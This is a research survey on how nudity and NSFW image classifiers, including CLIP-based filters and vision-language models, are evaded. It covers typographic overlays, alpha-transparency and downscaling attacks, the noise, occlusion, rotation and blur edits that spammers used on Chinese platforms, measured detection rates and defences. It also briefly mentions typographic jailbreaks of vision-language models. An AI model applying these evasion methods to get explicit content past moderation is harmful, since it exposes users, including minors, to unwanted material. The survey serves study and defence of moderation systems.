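A typographic attack can mislead a classifier built on CLIP by adding a word to an image that contradicts what the image shows. This works because many pictures on the web contain words that also appear in their descriptions, so CLIP learned to associate writing in an image with the image's content.

The effect on a nudity filter can be illustrated with embeddings. Suppose a filter flags any image whose similarity to the concept "nude" is above 0.25, and a photograph scores 0.30. An added word moves the photograph's embedding in a direction unrelated to nudity, by 0.8 times the embedding's original length. The similarity then becomes

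0.30 ÷ √(1 + 0.8²) ≈ 0.23

The photograph now passes the classifier, even though the part of its embedding that represents nudity hasn't changed. The added word only has to take up enough of the embedding to dilute that part.

This could affect Stable Diffusion's filter, which compares images with concepts in roughly this way. LAION's detector instead applies a small trained network to the embedding, so the effect of a word is harder to predict. *Open_nsfw* should be less affected by the meaning of words, because Yahoo trained it on labelled pictures without descriptions, but large letters could still change its score by covering part of the body or adding strong edges.

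Experiments have confirmed that text written on an image can also mislead general models. *Less is More* (2023) wrote on each ImageNet test picture the name of the category that CLIP was most likely to confuse with the correct one. This is a hard test because the word supports a mistake that the model was already prone to make. The paper proposes removing or blurring text in the training pictures so that CLIP relies less on it.

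*Dyslexify* (2025) instead finds the parts of a trained CLIP model that respond to writing and suppresses them without retraining the model. It also cites research in which typographic attacks bypassed the safety measures of vision-language models. Those attacks mostly aimed to make a model follow harmful instructions or produce harmful answers, which is a different task from judging an uploaded photograph.

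*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) is more relevant to moderation because it was motivated by the use of CLIP in systems that detect hateful content, but its experiments used ImageNet pictures and single words naming ImageNet categories. The researchers list as a limitation that the added word is visible, though this would matter little to someone posting a nude photograph.

None of these experiments measures how often a written word gets nudity past a classifier. Researchers could test this by running the same flagged photographs through the classifier with unrelated words, with meaningless shapes of the same size, and with no overlay. If words worked better than shapes, the classifier would be responding to their meaning as well as the area they cover.

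### Transparent images

Some attacks work because the viewer and the classifier receive different pictures. The classifier may correctly label the picture it receives, so making the classifier more accurate or robust would not help.

Transparency is one cause. Formats such as PNG can store a fourth value for each pixel, called alpha, alongside red, green and blue. Alpha ranges from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque. A browser uses it to blend the stored colour with the background of the page:

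displayed value = alpha × stored value + (1 − alpha) × background value

Suppose a pixel has a stored value of 60 and an alpha of 0.25. It appears as a light 206 on a white background (value 255) and as a nearly black 15 on a black one. Software that discards alpha before running a classifier passes on the stored 60, which a viewer sees on neither background. Across a whole image, such differences can give the classifier a different picture from the one a viewer sees.

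*Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) describes attacks of this kind on 16 vision systems, including GPT-4V and the object detector YOLOv5. The attacks required the visible and hidden pictures to have roughly matching light and dark areas. Xia and Chen followed in 2025 with AlphaDog, a faster method that needs no queries to the target. They reported a 100% success rate in tests of 6,500 images on 100 image-recognition systems, and checked with 20 people that viewers didn't notice anything unusual. They name content moderation as one possible application.

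These success rates are weak evidence about any particular nudity filter, because whether the attack works depends mainly on how a site's software handles transparency before the image reaches the model. If the software discards the alpha channel, even an excellent classifier will judge a different picture from the one people see. Blending the image with the right background first prevents this, though a weak classifier may still misjudge the picture.

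Evidence specific to nudity is limited. Yuan and colleagues found a pornographic advert that showed different content in Firefox and Chrome because one browser displayed it on a white background and the other on a black one. In a controlled experiment, they gave 250 pornographic images four levels of transparency and tested them on *open_nsfw* and Google's service. Slight transparency had little effect, but strong transparency made the images much harder to detect, especially for *open_nsfw*.

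That experiment tested a different weakness from the one AlphaDog exploits. Making an image more transparent lowers its contrast and weakens the edges that a classifier uses, much as blur does. The researchers did not hide a second picture in the file, so the results show how well the classifiers work on faint images, not how often a hidden picture would fool them.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) applies the same trick to object detectors for video. It proposes blending each frame with a black background before the model receives it, as standard video players do. For still images, a site would have to know which background its visitors see, and that may change between light and dark modes. The site could avoid this problem by blending the image once, classifying the result and publishing that version.

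### Images that change when they shrink

Resizing can also give the model a different picture from the one people see. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) describes an image that looks normal at full size but becomes another picture when software shrinks it for a classifier.

This is possible because, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains, many scaling methods do not use all pixels equally. Suppose software shrinks an image from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each 10-by-10 block. The small image then depends on only 1% of the original pixels. Someone who changes only those pixels can control the entire image the classifier receives, while the other 99% still show the original picture.

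Area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block, largely prevents this. If a block has 100 pixels, changing one from black to white moves the average by only 2.55 on the 0-to-255 scale. To replace the scaled-down image, an attacker would have to change so many pixels that the full-size image would look different too.

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) points out that the attack can work in either direction. A person might see a harmless picture while the model receives a harmful one, or see forbidden content that the model marks as harmless. The second case applies to nudity filters, but the experiments concern general image systems and give no success rate for nude photographs.

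The attack also depends on the classifier's input size and scaling method, which a commercial service may not publish. These determine which pixels remain after scaling, so an image prepared for one system may shrink normally in another. If a site resizes uploads before classifying and publishing them, visitors also see the resized image. The classifier could then process a different image only if its software shrinks the upload again.

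## Altered images found on live platforms

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers altered the images themselves. Yuan and colleagues instead looked for pornographic adverts that spammers had altered and posted on two Chinese platforms, the discussion forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. They collected 4,042,698 images in 2018 and found 4,353 such adverts, about one in 930.

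### How the researchers found the adverts

Between March and July, the researchers' crawler repeatedly visited the 150 latest posts in each of 63 busy Tieba forums, to improve its chances of reaching images before anyone deleted them. It collected 3,813,888 images, including 3,395 of the adverts (0.09%). In July and August, the researchers collected 228,810 images from comments under popular Weibo accounts, including 958 of the adverts (0.42%). The adverts were more common in the Weibo sample, but the researchers had chosen those comments because spammers favoured them.

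Spammers have to tell viewers how to reach them, so the researchers kept only images that contained writing or a QR code. They then used their own detector to look for explicit content. Finally, they ran the remaining images through *open_nsfw* and three commercial services, from Google, Baidu and Clarifai, and kept every image that at least one of the four failed to flag.

This procedure leaves out most nude photographs that ordinary users post, because they carry no contact details. It would also include any unaltered advert that one of the four detectors missed.

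### What the spammers did to the images

Yuan and colleagues sorted the alterations into seven types:

| Alteration | Adverts | Share of 4,353 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Occlusion (covering part of the body) | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Colour change | 160 | 3.7% |
| Texture, such as a brick-wall pattern | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlaid images | 46 | 1% |

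The shares add up to about 135% because spammers often combined alterations, so an advert with both noise and a sticker counts in two rows. The researchers found at least three types of alteration in 816 adverts, or 18.7%.

At least 88 of the adverts appear to have had none of the seven alterations, unless the researchers used finer categories when they counted the 816 adverts with three or more. The table's counts add up to 5,897, and those 816 adverts account for at least 2,448 of that total, which leaves at most 3,449 for the other 3,537 adverts.

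The audits of commercial services cover only part of what spammers do. Noise, the most common alteration in the adverts, was also among the most effective edits in the audit by Alecci and colleagues. But neither that audit nor Li and colleagues' tests of plain edits included rotation, which spammers used in about a quarter of the adverts, or stickers, which they used in about a third. Spammers also posted many animated images, which Yuan and colleagues describe as eye-catching and hard to detect. Tests on still photographs don't measure how well a site handles animated images.

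The adverts came from an organised trade. Most promoted sexual products such as videos, websites and apps, while some promoted gambling, drugs or goods for video games. The researchers linked them to 3,080 Tieba accounts and 472 Weibo accounts, and concluded after manual checks that spammers had taken over at least 377 of these from ordinary users. QR codes were the most common form of contact, and one code, which led to a pornographic app, appeared in 669 different adverts. Some spammers distorted their codes so that common scanning software couldn't read them but the scanner in WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, could. Spammers also reposted adverts heavily, with 251 accounts posting one advert a total of 4,171 times. The largest campaign ran for three months and used 1,325 adverts and 1,314 accounts to promote at least seven sexual apps. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted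 89% of the Tieba accounts, while 85% of the Weibo accounts were still active. But Weibo had had less time to act, because the researchers had stopped collecting its images only five days earlier.

The three largest campaigns account for 56% of the 4,353 adverts, so the technique counts are less representative than the total suggests. In the largest campaign, 1,238 adverts, or 28% of the whole collection, were versions of the same picture with different alterations. If the spammers behind one of these campaigns had preferred blur to noise, the order of the table could have changed. The counts are better evidence of which methods spammers use than of how popular each method is.

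### How many adverts the detectors caught

*Open_nsfw* did best of the four detectors, but it still missed 2,625 of the adverts.

| Detector | Adverts caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| *open_nsfw* | 1,728 | 39.7% |
| Baidu | 1,546 | 35.5% |
| Google | 1,310 | 30.1% |
| Clarifai | 1,242 | 28.5% |

The researchers report Google's rate as 30.9%, but 1,310 is 30.1% of 4,353. The four detectors all missed the same 35.6% of the adverts, so a site that ran all four and blocked anything that any of them flagged would have caught 64.4%.

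These rates understate how well the detectors perform on altered adverts, because the researchers' collection excluded any advert that all four detectors caught. If the crawl had also picked up another 4,353 altered adverts that every detector caught, including them would raise *open_nsfw*'s detection rate from 39.7% to 69.8% and halve the share that all four missed, to 17.8%. The rates can't be corrected because nobody knows how many such adverts there were.

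The crawl probably lowered the rates further, because it could find only pictures that were still online, and the easiest ones to recognise may already have gone. The researchers' own detector raised them. An advert could enter the collection only if that detector recognised the explicit content, so images that fooled all five detectors are missing.

Baidu's results depended heavily on the choice of images. In the test by Li and colleagues, Baidu caught nearly all the pornographic pictures, even in greyscale or with Gaussian noise, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the adverts in the crawl. Most of those adverts came from a forum that Baidu runs, where spammers had reason to keep using images that stayed online.

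The detection rates cannot be converted into attack success rates without the original pictures. Some of the originals might have passed the classifiers unaltered, and the text and QR codes that spammers added could also have affected the scores.

### The search for near-invisible changes

Yuan and colleagues also searched the adverts for signs of the gradient attacks studied in most research on adversarial examples. They looked for images that had got past all four detectors with changes too small to notice. They found none, even when they included images without advertising on them.

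The researchers' detector might have been unable to find images altered with gradient methods. To check, they made 200 adversarial examples against *open_nsfw* with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to find very small perturbations. *Open_nsfw* classified all 200 as harmless, but the researchers' detector caught 196. They concluded that spammers probably relied on a fixed set of edits rather than gradients.

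The check strengthens that conclusion, but the researchers looked only at images that had passed all four detectors, so they could have missed a gradient attack that worked on just one. A perturbation computed on *open_nsfw* might well fail against Google, Baidu or Clarifai, because attacks often transfer poorly between models. Still, spammers had little reason to use gradient attacks, since a third of the adverts got past every detector with much cruder methods.

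### A small check on Twitter

In a smaller search on Twitter, the researchers found six altered adverts among 80,000 images from popular tweets. That is about one in 13,000, roughly a fourteenth of the rate on the Chinese platforms. The estimate is rough because six cases could plausibly turn up by chance if the expected number were anywhere from about 2 to 13.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter rules in China, where platforms regularly remove explicit content, so spammers have more reason to disguise it. This is plausible, but the Weibo images came from comments, where spammers were known to post, while the Twitter images came from popular tweets. A search of the replies to those tweets might have found more altered images.

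A low rate of altered images could also mean that a site has little pornography or that spammers can post it there without disguise. To tell these cases apart, researchers would also have to count the unaltered pornographic adverts on each site.

### Newer evidence from social networks

The 2018 crawl appears to be the only published count of altered pornographic images on live platforms. Later field studies, some of them much larger, measured other things.

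Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter*, searched Twitter from November 2022 to April 2023 and found 12.4 million posts promoting illicit goods or services. Pornography and sexual services made up 69.78%, about 8.7 million posts. The researchers identified the posts from their text, so their figures don't show how many posts contained nudity or how many pictures were altered. They had also tested a classifier that used pictures, but it was hardly more accurate and required downloading and processing every image.

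The evasion methods that Wang and colleagues describe mostly involve words. Spammers added popular hashtags, used slang that outsiders wouldn't recognise, and moved their message from the main text into usernames, poll options or attached pictures. Putting words in a picture hides them from a text filter, which is a different problem from hiding nudity from an image classifier, although one advert can do both.

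More than 90% of the posts in this study were still online after two months, but almost 80% had disappeared after six. Account suspensions caused 91.59% of the disappearances. Posts that disappeared quickly came from accounts with an average of 379 illicit posts in the collection, compared with 62 for posts that lasted longer. The researchers found no other significant difference between the two groups. This suggests that Twitter often caught spammers by how much they posted, in which case disguising each picture better would not have protected them for long.

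Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VModA*, write that people now hide NSFW content in collages, small details and artistic styles, and that these images often evade existing detectors. They assume people use simple tactics rather than sophisticated attacks, which agrees with the findings from 2018. They propose a moderation system but don't measure how common such images are. Their test on real uploads used memes from one website, so it can't show how often spammers or ordinary users disguise nudity elsewhere.

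In a British survey, 55% of teenagers aged 14 to 17 had come across inappropriate sexual or violent content online. This shows that moderation lets a lot through, but not why. The images may have fooled a classifier, scored below a site's threshold or never gone through a classifier.

### Images that a site could have caught

A nude image can stay online even if the site has a classifier that would detect it, because the site may not run the classifier on every image. Suppose people upload 1,000 nude images to a site. The site never runs its classifier on 100 of them, and the classifier misses 5% of the other 900. In total, 145 images get through, and a perfect classifier would have stopped only 45 of them.

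The 2018 crawl contains a hint of this problem. Baidu's commercial detector flagged 1,546 of the adverts, so even if those included all 958 from Weibo, at least 588 came from Baidu's own forum, Tieba. Baidu may have used a different model or a higher threshold on Tieba, or the crawler may have reached those pictures shortly before Baidu removed them.

A later investigation of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested the same possibility more directly. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates the algorithms of technology platforms, reported in *Pay-to-Play* (2025) that Meta had approved and distributed more than 3,000 pornographic adverts over the previous year. The adverts promoted sexual-enhancement products and dating sites, and many used AI-generated material. People in the European Union saw them more than 8 million times.

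The investigators then posted many of the same explicit images on Facebook and Instagram as ordinary users. The news article *Meta allowed pornographic ads that break its content moderation rules* (2025) reports that Meta quickly removed those posts for breaking its rules. Because the images were the same, any difference in how Meta treated them must have come from something else, such as who posted them, when, or which checks Meta applied.

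AI Forensics concludes that Meta can detect pornography but exempts paying advertisers. Its test is good evidence that the images weren't too hard to recognise, but weaker evidence that the exemption is deliberate. Meta might run the same classifier on adverts with a higher threshold, or it might have improved the classifier between approving the adverts and removing the posts. It may also apply extra checks to new accounts that post explicit pictures. A stronger test would submit each image as an advert and as a post at the same time, and record the reason for every decision.

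Whichever explanation is right, these adverts shouldn't be counted as successful attacks on a classifier, because Meta removed the same images without anyone first undoing an alteration.

Other reports confirm that explicit adverts have appeared repeatedly on Meta's platforms. The technology news site 404 Media found explicit pornography in Facebook adverts, most of which were still running after Meta had begun to remove some. Indicator's *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta* counted more than 3,000 adverts that broke Meta's rules. Over 1,000 of them were for "nudifiers", which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. Most of the adverts appeared after June 2025, when Meta announced new ways to detect nudifier advertising.

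Adverts for sexual services don't always show nudity, so counting them doesn't measure how often nudity classifiers fail. Most of the 3,506 adverts in Indicator's *Meta ran thousands of pornbait ads for fraudulent networks* showed women in revealing clothes beside a promise of explicit video. A classifier could have correctly passed those pictures as non-nude, even though the adverts broke Meta's rule against sexual solicitation. Only a few adverts contained short pornographic clips with text laid over them, similar to the covered images from the 2018 crawl, and Indicator didn't test whether the text affected a classifier.

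Meta often attributes such failures to evasion. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 adverts between February 2026 and its publication later that year. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around moderation. But 5,909 of the adverts, just over half, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. The company could have searched for those by name, without an image classifier. Spammers may still have disguised some of the pictures, but nobody has published a count.

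## Why simple changes succeed

Researchers have suggested several reasons why an ordinary edit can get a nude photograph past a classifier. The training data may lack edited pictures, the classifier may depend on colour and fine detail that the edit destroys, or the photograph may already have scored close to the threshold. The uploader can also make changes that anyone would notice, and a site can't make its filter very strict without flagging many harmless pictures. These explanations could all be true at once. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one thing, such as the training data, and keep the rest the same. Other results are often equally consistent with more than one explanation.

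### Pictures missing from the training data

A classifier learns from examples, so it may fail on a kind of picture that its developers never included. An experiment by Yuan and colleagues can reveal such gaps. They altered each of their 250 pornographic images using four settings each of noise, blur, rotation and colour change, in addition to the four levels of transparency described earlier. They ran all 5,250 images, including the originals, through *open_nsfw* and Google's service.

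Turning an image by 90 or 180 degrees had little effect on either classifier, but turning it by 45 or 135 degrees made the nudity much harder to detect. (The list of settings gives 145 degrees instead of 135, probably a misprint.) Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training sets may have lacked pictures turned to diagonal angles. This is plausible, because photographs of people lying down show bodies at right angles to those of people standing, whereas few people publish photographs tilted by 45 degrees.

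However, a diagonal turn also does more damage. A right-angle turn moves every pixel without changing its value. After a 45-degree turn, the corners of a square photograph stick out of the frame. If the software cuts them off, about 17% of the picture is lost. If it enlarges the frame and fills the gaps with a plain colour, the photograph covers only half the area, and the body shrinks to about 71% of its former height when the classifier resizes the image. Either effect could lower the score even if the training set contained plenty of tilted photographs. Testing upright photographs, shrunk and surrounded by the same blank border, as a control would help to separate the explanations.

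The detector that Yuan and colleagues built for their crawl provides stronger evidence for the role of training data. They trained one version with 50,000 harmless pictures of celebrities. For a second version they added 17,000 pictures of women in casual clothes, and for a third they added 20,000 pictures of athletes and 15,000 of single body parts or items of clothing. They tested all three on pictures from social media, half of them altered pornographic adverts. The chance that a randomly chosen explicit picture would score higher than a randomly chosen non-explicit one rose from 64% with the first version to 72% with the second and 94% with the third.

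The detector got better at recognising disguised pornography because it had learned from more varied harmless pictures, including ones with a lot of bare skin, even though none of the added pictures was an altered nude. The harmless set also doubled in size, so part of the gain could come from having more pictures. Still, the researchers tested this directly on nudity, and changing the training data changed the results.

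Adding edited pictures to a classifier's training set may not help it recognise pictures edited in other ways. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) describes networks trained from scratch on distorted photographs of everyday objects, with a different distortion for each network. Training on one distortion did not generally improve results on the others. A developer who adds grainy nudes to a training set therefore can't assume that the classifier will also recognise blurred ones.

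Models trained on huge web collections complicate this explanation. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched 400 million web images and easily found noisy and blurred pictures like those in ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test. They argue that newer models may do well on that test partly because their training data included such pictures. To check, they designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from small unrelated pictures or changing its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Models that had levelled off at high scores on ImageNet-C did much worse on the new test, and their scores varied more.

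If grain and blur are common in web pictures, unfamiliarity with them is a poor explanation on its own for the failures of OpenAI's service, which is based on GPT-4o. But a model may have been trained on millions of grainy street scenes and very few grainy nudes labelled as explicit. Outside researchers can't check this because OpenAI, Amazon and Google have not published the training pictures for their moderation services.

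### Colour and skin

Yuan and colleagues also turned their 250 images grey, blue, green or red. Red images were the easiest for both classifiers to detect, and green ones were the hardest. The researchers note that red was the closest of these colours to skin, and conclude that both classifiers use colour, probably skin colour.

The experiment shows that changing the colour changes the score, but the reason is less clear. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs would have had few examples of green people, so a lack of such training data could also explain the result. The tints may also have differed in brightness and contrast.

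The audit by Alecci and colleagues helps to separate the effect of colour from that of light and shade. One edit reorders the red, green and blue channels, which gives skin an unnatural colour but keeps the structure of the picture. Only 3.12% of the images that Amazon had flagged passed after this edit, and 1.77% passed in greyscale, compared with nearly 44% after colour inversion.

A patch of skin with red, green and blue values of 200, 150 and 120 has a brightness, a weighted average of the three, of about 162 out of 255. Swapping red and blue makes the patch bluish but only lowers its brightness to about 147. Inversion also makes it bluish, but lowers its brightness to about 93. Across the whole picture, inversion swaps highlights and shadows. This probably caused most of Amazon's failures on inverted images, since removing or scrambling the colour did so little by itself.

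Colour therefore affects the scores, but removing it rarely changes the decision on clear-cut pornography. Older filters that counted skin-coloured pixels would have failed on almost every greyscale photograph.

### Edges

Yuan and colleagues examined the first layer of *open_nsfw* to find out why the alterations worked. This layer applies 64 learned filters to the picture, many of which respond to edges. The researchers compared the filters' output for original images and for images altered in each of the seven ways they had found in the adverts. They concluded that the alterations significantly degraded the edge features.

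Blur weakens an edge by spreading it out. If the brightness jumps by 60 between two neighbouring pixels at the outline of a body, averaging over a width of five pixels turns the jump into five steps of 12. Noise leaves the jump in place but adds random jumps of similar size all over the picture. Transparency lowers the contrast, so every jump shrinks.

The only evidence is pictures of the filters' output, which don't measure how much each edge weakened or link the weakening to the classifier's decisions. A large change in the first layer's output doesn't always change the score. Rotating a photograph by a right angle turns horizontal edges into vertical ones, yet it barely affected the scores, so later layers can evidently compensate for some changes. A better test would replace the output of a few filters at a time with their output for the unaltered photograph, and record which replacements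 bring the score back up.

Noise lowered the scores sharply at the weakest of the four settings and only a little more at the others, the strongest of which had less than twice the variance of the weakest. Even the weakest setting produced heavy grain, so the experiment provides little evidence about light noise, although Yuan and colleagues describe noise as effective at low intensity. Google's service was more sensitive to noise than *open_nsfw* and less sensitive to blur and transparency, so the two classifiers probably depend on somewhat different details.

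### The texture debate

The idea that neural networks depend on texture became well known through an experiment that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They used software to give one object the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and recorded which of the two a network or a person named. People chose the shape 96% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 only 22%, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024).

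Networks' reliance on texture seemed to explain much of why simple edits fool them. Noise and blur destroy fine texture but leave the outline of a body, so a person would still recognise it when a network did not. *Open_nsfw* is a thin ResNet-50, which made this explanation seem even more likely to apply.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenges the 2019 conclusion and argues that the experiment's design favoured texture. In the combined pictures, the texture covered the background as well as the object, and it included colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

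Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time by smoothing away texture, removing colour, or cutting each picture into tiles and shuffling them. Shuffling breaks up an object's overall shape and, if the tiles are small, its parts too. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained on 800 pictures of everyday objects.

| What the researchers weakened | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with modern training | CLIP | People |
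|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Colour | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Overall shape (3×3 tiles) | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Local shape (6×6 tiles) | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% | 76.3% |

The standard network stayed fairly accurate without much texture or colour, but lost most of its accuracy when the small tiles broke up local shapes. Noise and strong blur damage these shapes along with the texture, so the finding still helps to explain why such edits work. It puts more weight on the loss of short stretches of outline and recognisable parts than on the loss of surface patterns.

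The texture result is less decisive than it looks. The researchers found that this kind of smoothing left about half the texture in the pictures, so the 79.5% accuracy was measured while some texture remained. They also chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and accuracy might have fallen further on less typical photographs.

The two ResNet-50 columns offer causal evidence about training because the architecture is the same in both. The newer training procedure raised the accuracy kept under small tiles from 27.6% to 61.8%, so dependence on local shape is not a fixed property of this kind of network. The new procedure combined stronger regularisation, more varied alterations of the training pictures and a longer schedule, and the comparison can't show which of these helped.

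None of these networks was a nudity classifier, and the features a network relies on can vary with its task. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 models trained on medical images depended more on colour, while models for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A nudity classifier could differ from all of them. Running the same tests on *open_nsfw* would show whether that classifier does.

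### Images that start near the threshold

Whether an edited image passes depends on how far its original score was above the threshold and how much the edit lowers that score. Suppose a classifier flags everything above 0.5, and an edit lowers the total from which the score is calculated by 1. In the linear model used earlier to explain gradient attacks, a photograph that scored 0.55 would fall to 0.31 and pass, while one that scored 0.99 would fall only to 0.97 and still be flagged.

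In their work on gradient attacks, Qu and colleagues found that the confidence of four conventional classifiers was generally lower for images on which an attack had succeeded. They suggest that these images lay closer to the decision boundary and were easier to push across it.

Distance from the boundary can't fully explain why attacks succeed. LAION's detector had similar median confidence on real and AI-generated images, yet attacks succeeded more often on the AI-generated ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the larger increase in error mentioned earlier. An image can therefore be vulnerable because it starts close to the boundary or because changes to it strongly affect the classifier's output.

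The confidence analysis is also only a correlation, so a low score may not be what makes an image vulnerable. A photograph with a small or badly lit figure might both score low at first and lose more of its useful detail when edited. The attacks used gradients, and the images covered several kinds of unsafe content besides nudity. Random noise of the same small size almost never changed a decision, so hardly any of the tested images can have been close enough to the threshold for just any slight change to alter the result.

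The closest evidence on ordinary edits comes from Alecci and colleagues, who found that some pornographic images got past OpenAI's service with very little blur or noise, while others needed much more. Differences in the images' scores before editing would produce this spread, but so would differences in lighting, pose or image size. OpenAI returns a score for each category, so researchers could compare images with similar starting scores and see how much the spread shrinks.

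Lowering the threshold could make a site appear less robust even as it catches more altered nudity. If the scores stay fixed, a lower threshold cannot increase the number of edited nudes that pass. The attack success rate could still rise, because the site would also flag some unaltered images that had previously passed, and their scores would be just above the new threshold.

### Freedom to make visible changes

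Spammers can change an image visibly, whereas most research on adversarial examples requires changes to be imperceptible. Yuan and colleagues assume only that people must still recognise what the distorted image shows. This allows nearly all imperceptible changes, as well as heavy grain, negatives, tints and stickers. In a photographic negative, a pixel value of 0.7 becomes 0.3, a change of 0.4, which is 40 times the limit of 0.01 that Qu and colleagues used.

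Giving an attacker more images to choose from cannot weaken the best available attack, because every earlier option remains available. However, an edit chosen without any knowledge of the classifier may still fail.

Stronger edits often work better. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, heavy blur and transparency lowered scores much more than mild versions did. In the audit by Alecci and colleagues, success rates rose as they allowed images less similar to the originals. Both teams varied the strength of the edits and kept the photographs and classifiers the same, so the results are evidence that the added strength caused the difference.

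The size of a change to the pixels doesn't reliably predict whether it will fool a classifier. Turning a photograph upside down changes most of its pixel values, often by a large amount, but had little effect on either classifier. To fool a classifier, an edit has to remove or disguise information that the classifier uses but a viewer doesn't need.

How far an attacker can exploit simple changes depends on how much better people recognize the altered images than classifiers do. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, people kept about three-quarters of their accuracy when images were cut into small tiles and shuffled, while the standard ResNet-50 kept just over a quarter. The participants saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. Website visitors can look for as long as they like and zoom in, so the real gap may be wider.

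The gap between models and people can also close. Li, Klein and colleagues collected 11,400 answers from 19 people who had 2.5 seconds to view each artificially distorted picture of an everyday object. The best models named the objects as well as the best people did, or better. If a nudity classifier did as well on ordinary edits, an uploader would have to spoil the picture for viewers to get it through.

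### The cost of false alarms

A site could catch more altered nudes by lowering its threshold, but it would also flag more harmless pictures. Suppose people upload a million pictures a day and 1% of them are nude. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the 990,000 harmless pictures, the site gets 4,950 false alarms a day. If lowering the threshold increases that rate to 2%, the site would get 19,800.

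Suppose the lower threshold also raises the share of nudes caught from 90% to 95%. The site then catches 500 more of its 10,000 nude pictures and wrongly flags 14,850 more harmless ones, or about 30 for every extra nude caught. If a reviewer needs ten seconds for each picture, the additional false alarms alone take 41 hours of work a day. The share of flagged pictures that are nude falls from about 65% to 32%.

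The same change looks better on a site where 10% of uploads are nude. It would catch 5,000 more nudes and wrongly flag 13,500 more harmless pictures, which is fewer than three for each extra nude caught. Two sites with the same classifier could therefore reasonably choose different thresholds, and the site with less nudity would often choose the more lenient one.

Real classifiers show a similar trade-off, although comparing different models is not the same as moving one model's threshold. In tests by Riccio and colleagues, the port of *open_nsfw* caught much more of the pornography than Bumble's model but also flagged far more art, so neither would suit a site that allows paintings and bans pornography.

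A site might accept some misses to avoid false alarms, but that doesn't explain why an edit lowers a picture's score. False alarms also don't always limit the threshold. In tests by AlDahoul and colleagues, OpenAI's service raised no false alarms, although it missed a third of the nude photographs. The trade-off between misses and false alarms also depends on the classifier. Yuan and colleagues made explicit and harmless pictures easier to separate by adding athletes and bare limbs to their training set, which lets a site catch more nudity at the same false-alarm rate.

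### Vision-language models

The uploader's freedom to alter images and the harm from false alarms affect any classifier, including vision-language models. Researchers would need to test whether these models depend on particular visual details as the older networks do.

Vision-language models seem less dependent on texture. When Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues showed them the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the models that could answer multiple-choice questions chose the shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. The objections by Burgert and colleagues also apply to these figures, because the same set of pictures was used.

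Coarse and fine detail may matter more for noise and blur. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis et al., 2026) combined the coarse light and shade of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse detail 79.5% of the time, while none of the models, which included recent versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma, exceeded 61.0%. Pixel noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so a model that relies on fine detail more than people do should also be more affected by noise. The paper did not test this on noisy photographs or on nudity. People's score may also depend on how large the pictures appeared on their screens, since fine detail is harder to see in a small picture.

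Telling the model to ignore grain only partly fixes the problem. In the 2026 experiments, prompts written to draw attention to coarse detail raised the share of matching answers in four models from a range of 42–60% to 57–68%. Prompts that asked for the object shown in a particular colour channel helped even less, while prompts about the left or right half of a picture worked almost perfectly. The models' internal representations contained clear information about position but much weaker information about colour channels, and prompts can't easily bring out information that a representation barely contains.

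The models could use coarse detail more than the tests with prompts suggested. In two of the models, the researchers added a short sequence of trained values to the vision encoder's input and left the rest unchanged. The share of answers based on coarse detail rose from about 56% in one model and 60% in the other to about 99% in both. This is causal evidence that the balance between coarse and fine detail can be adjusted, at least for everyday objects.

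Model size made little consistent difference to most of these preferences, but it did matter for text overlays. When a picture of one object had the name of another written across it, the smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the pictured object only 29.4% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the largest. A site that runs a small model to save money may therefore be more vulnerable to misleading words in an image.

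The models also usually gave one object most of the probability, even when a picture contained two. If they treat altered nudes the same way, they could wrongly label a picture "safe" with high confidence, and a site that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would publish it unchecked.

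## Tests of defences

A site can clean up a picture before classifying it, examine each person in it separately, train its classifier on altered pictures, or use a larger model or several models together. Researchers have tested all of these defences, though often on pictures of everyday objects instead of nudity. Many of the tests reuse attacks designed for undefended classifiers. This can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an uploader who knows about the defence can change tactics. A harder test uses an informed attacker, who designs the attack to get past the defence.

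### Cleaning filters

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. It works well against salt-and-pepper noise because stray black and white pixels are at the ends of the range and are rarely the middle value. A Gaussian filter, or Gaussian blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so random changes partly cancel out.

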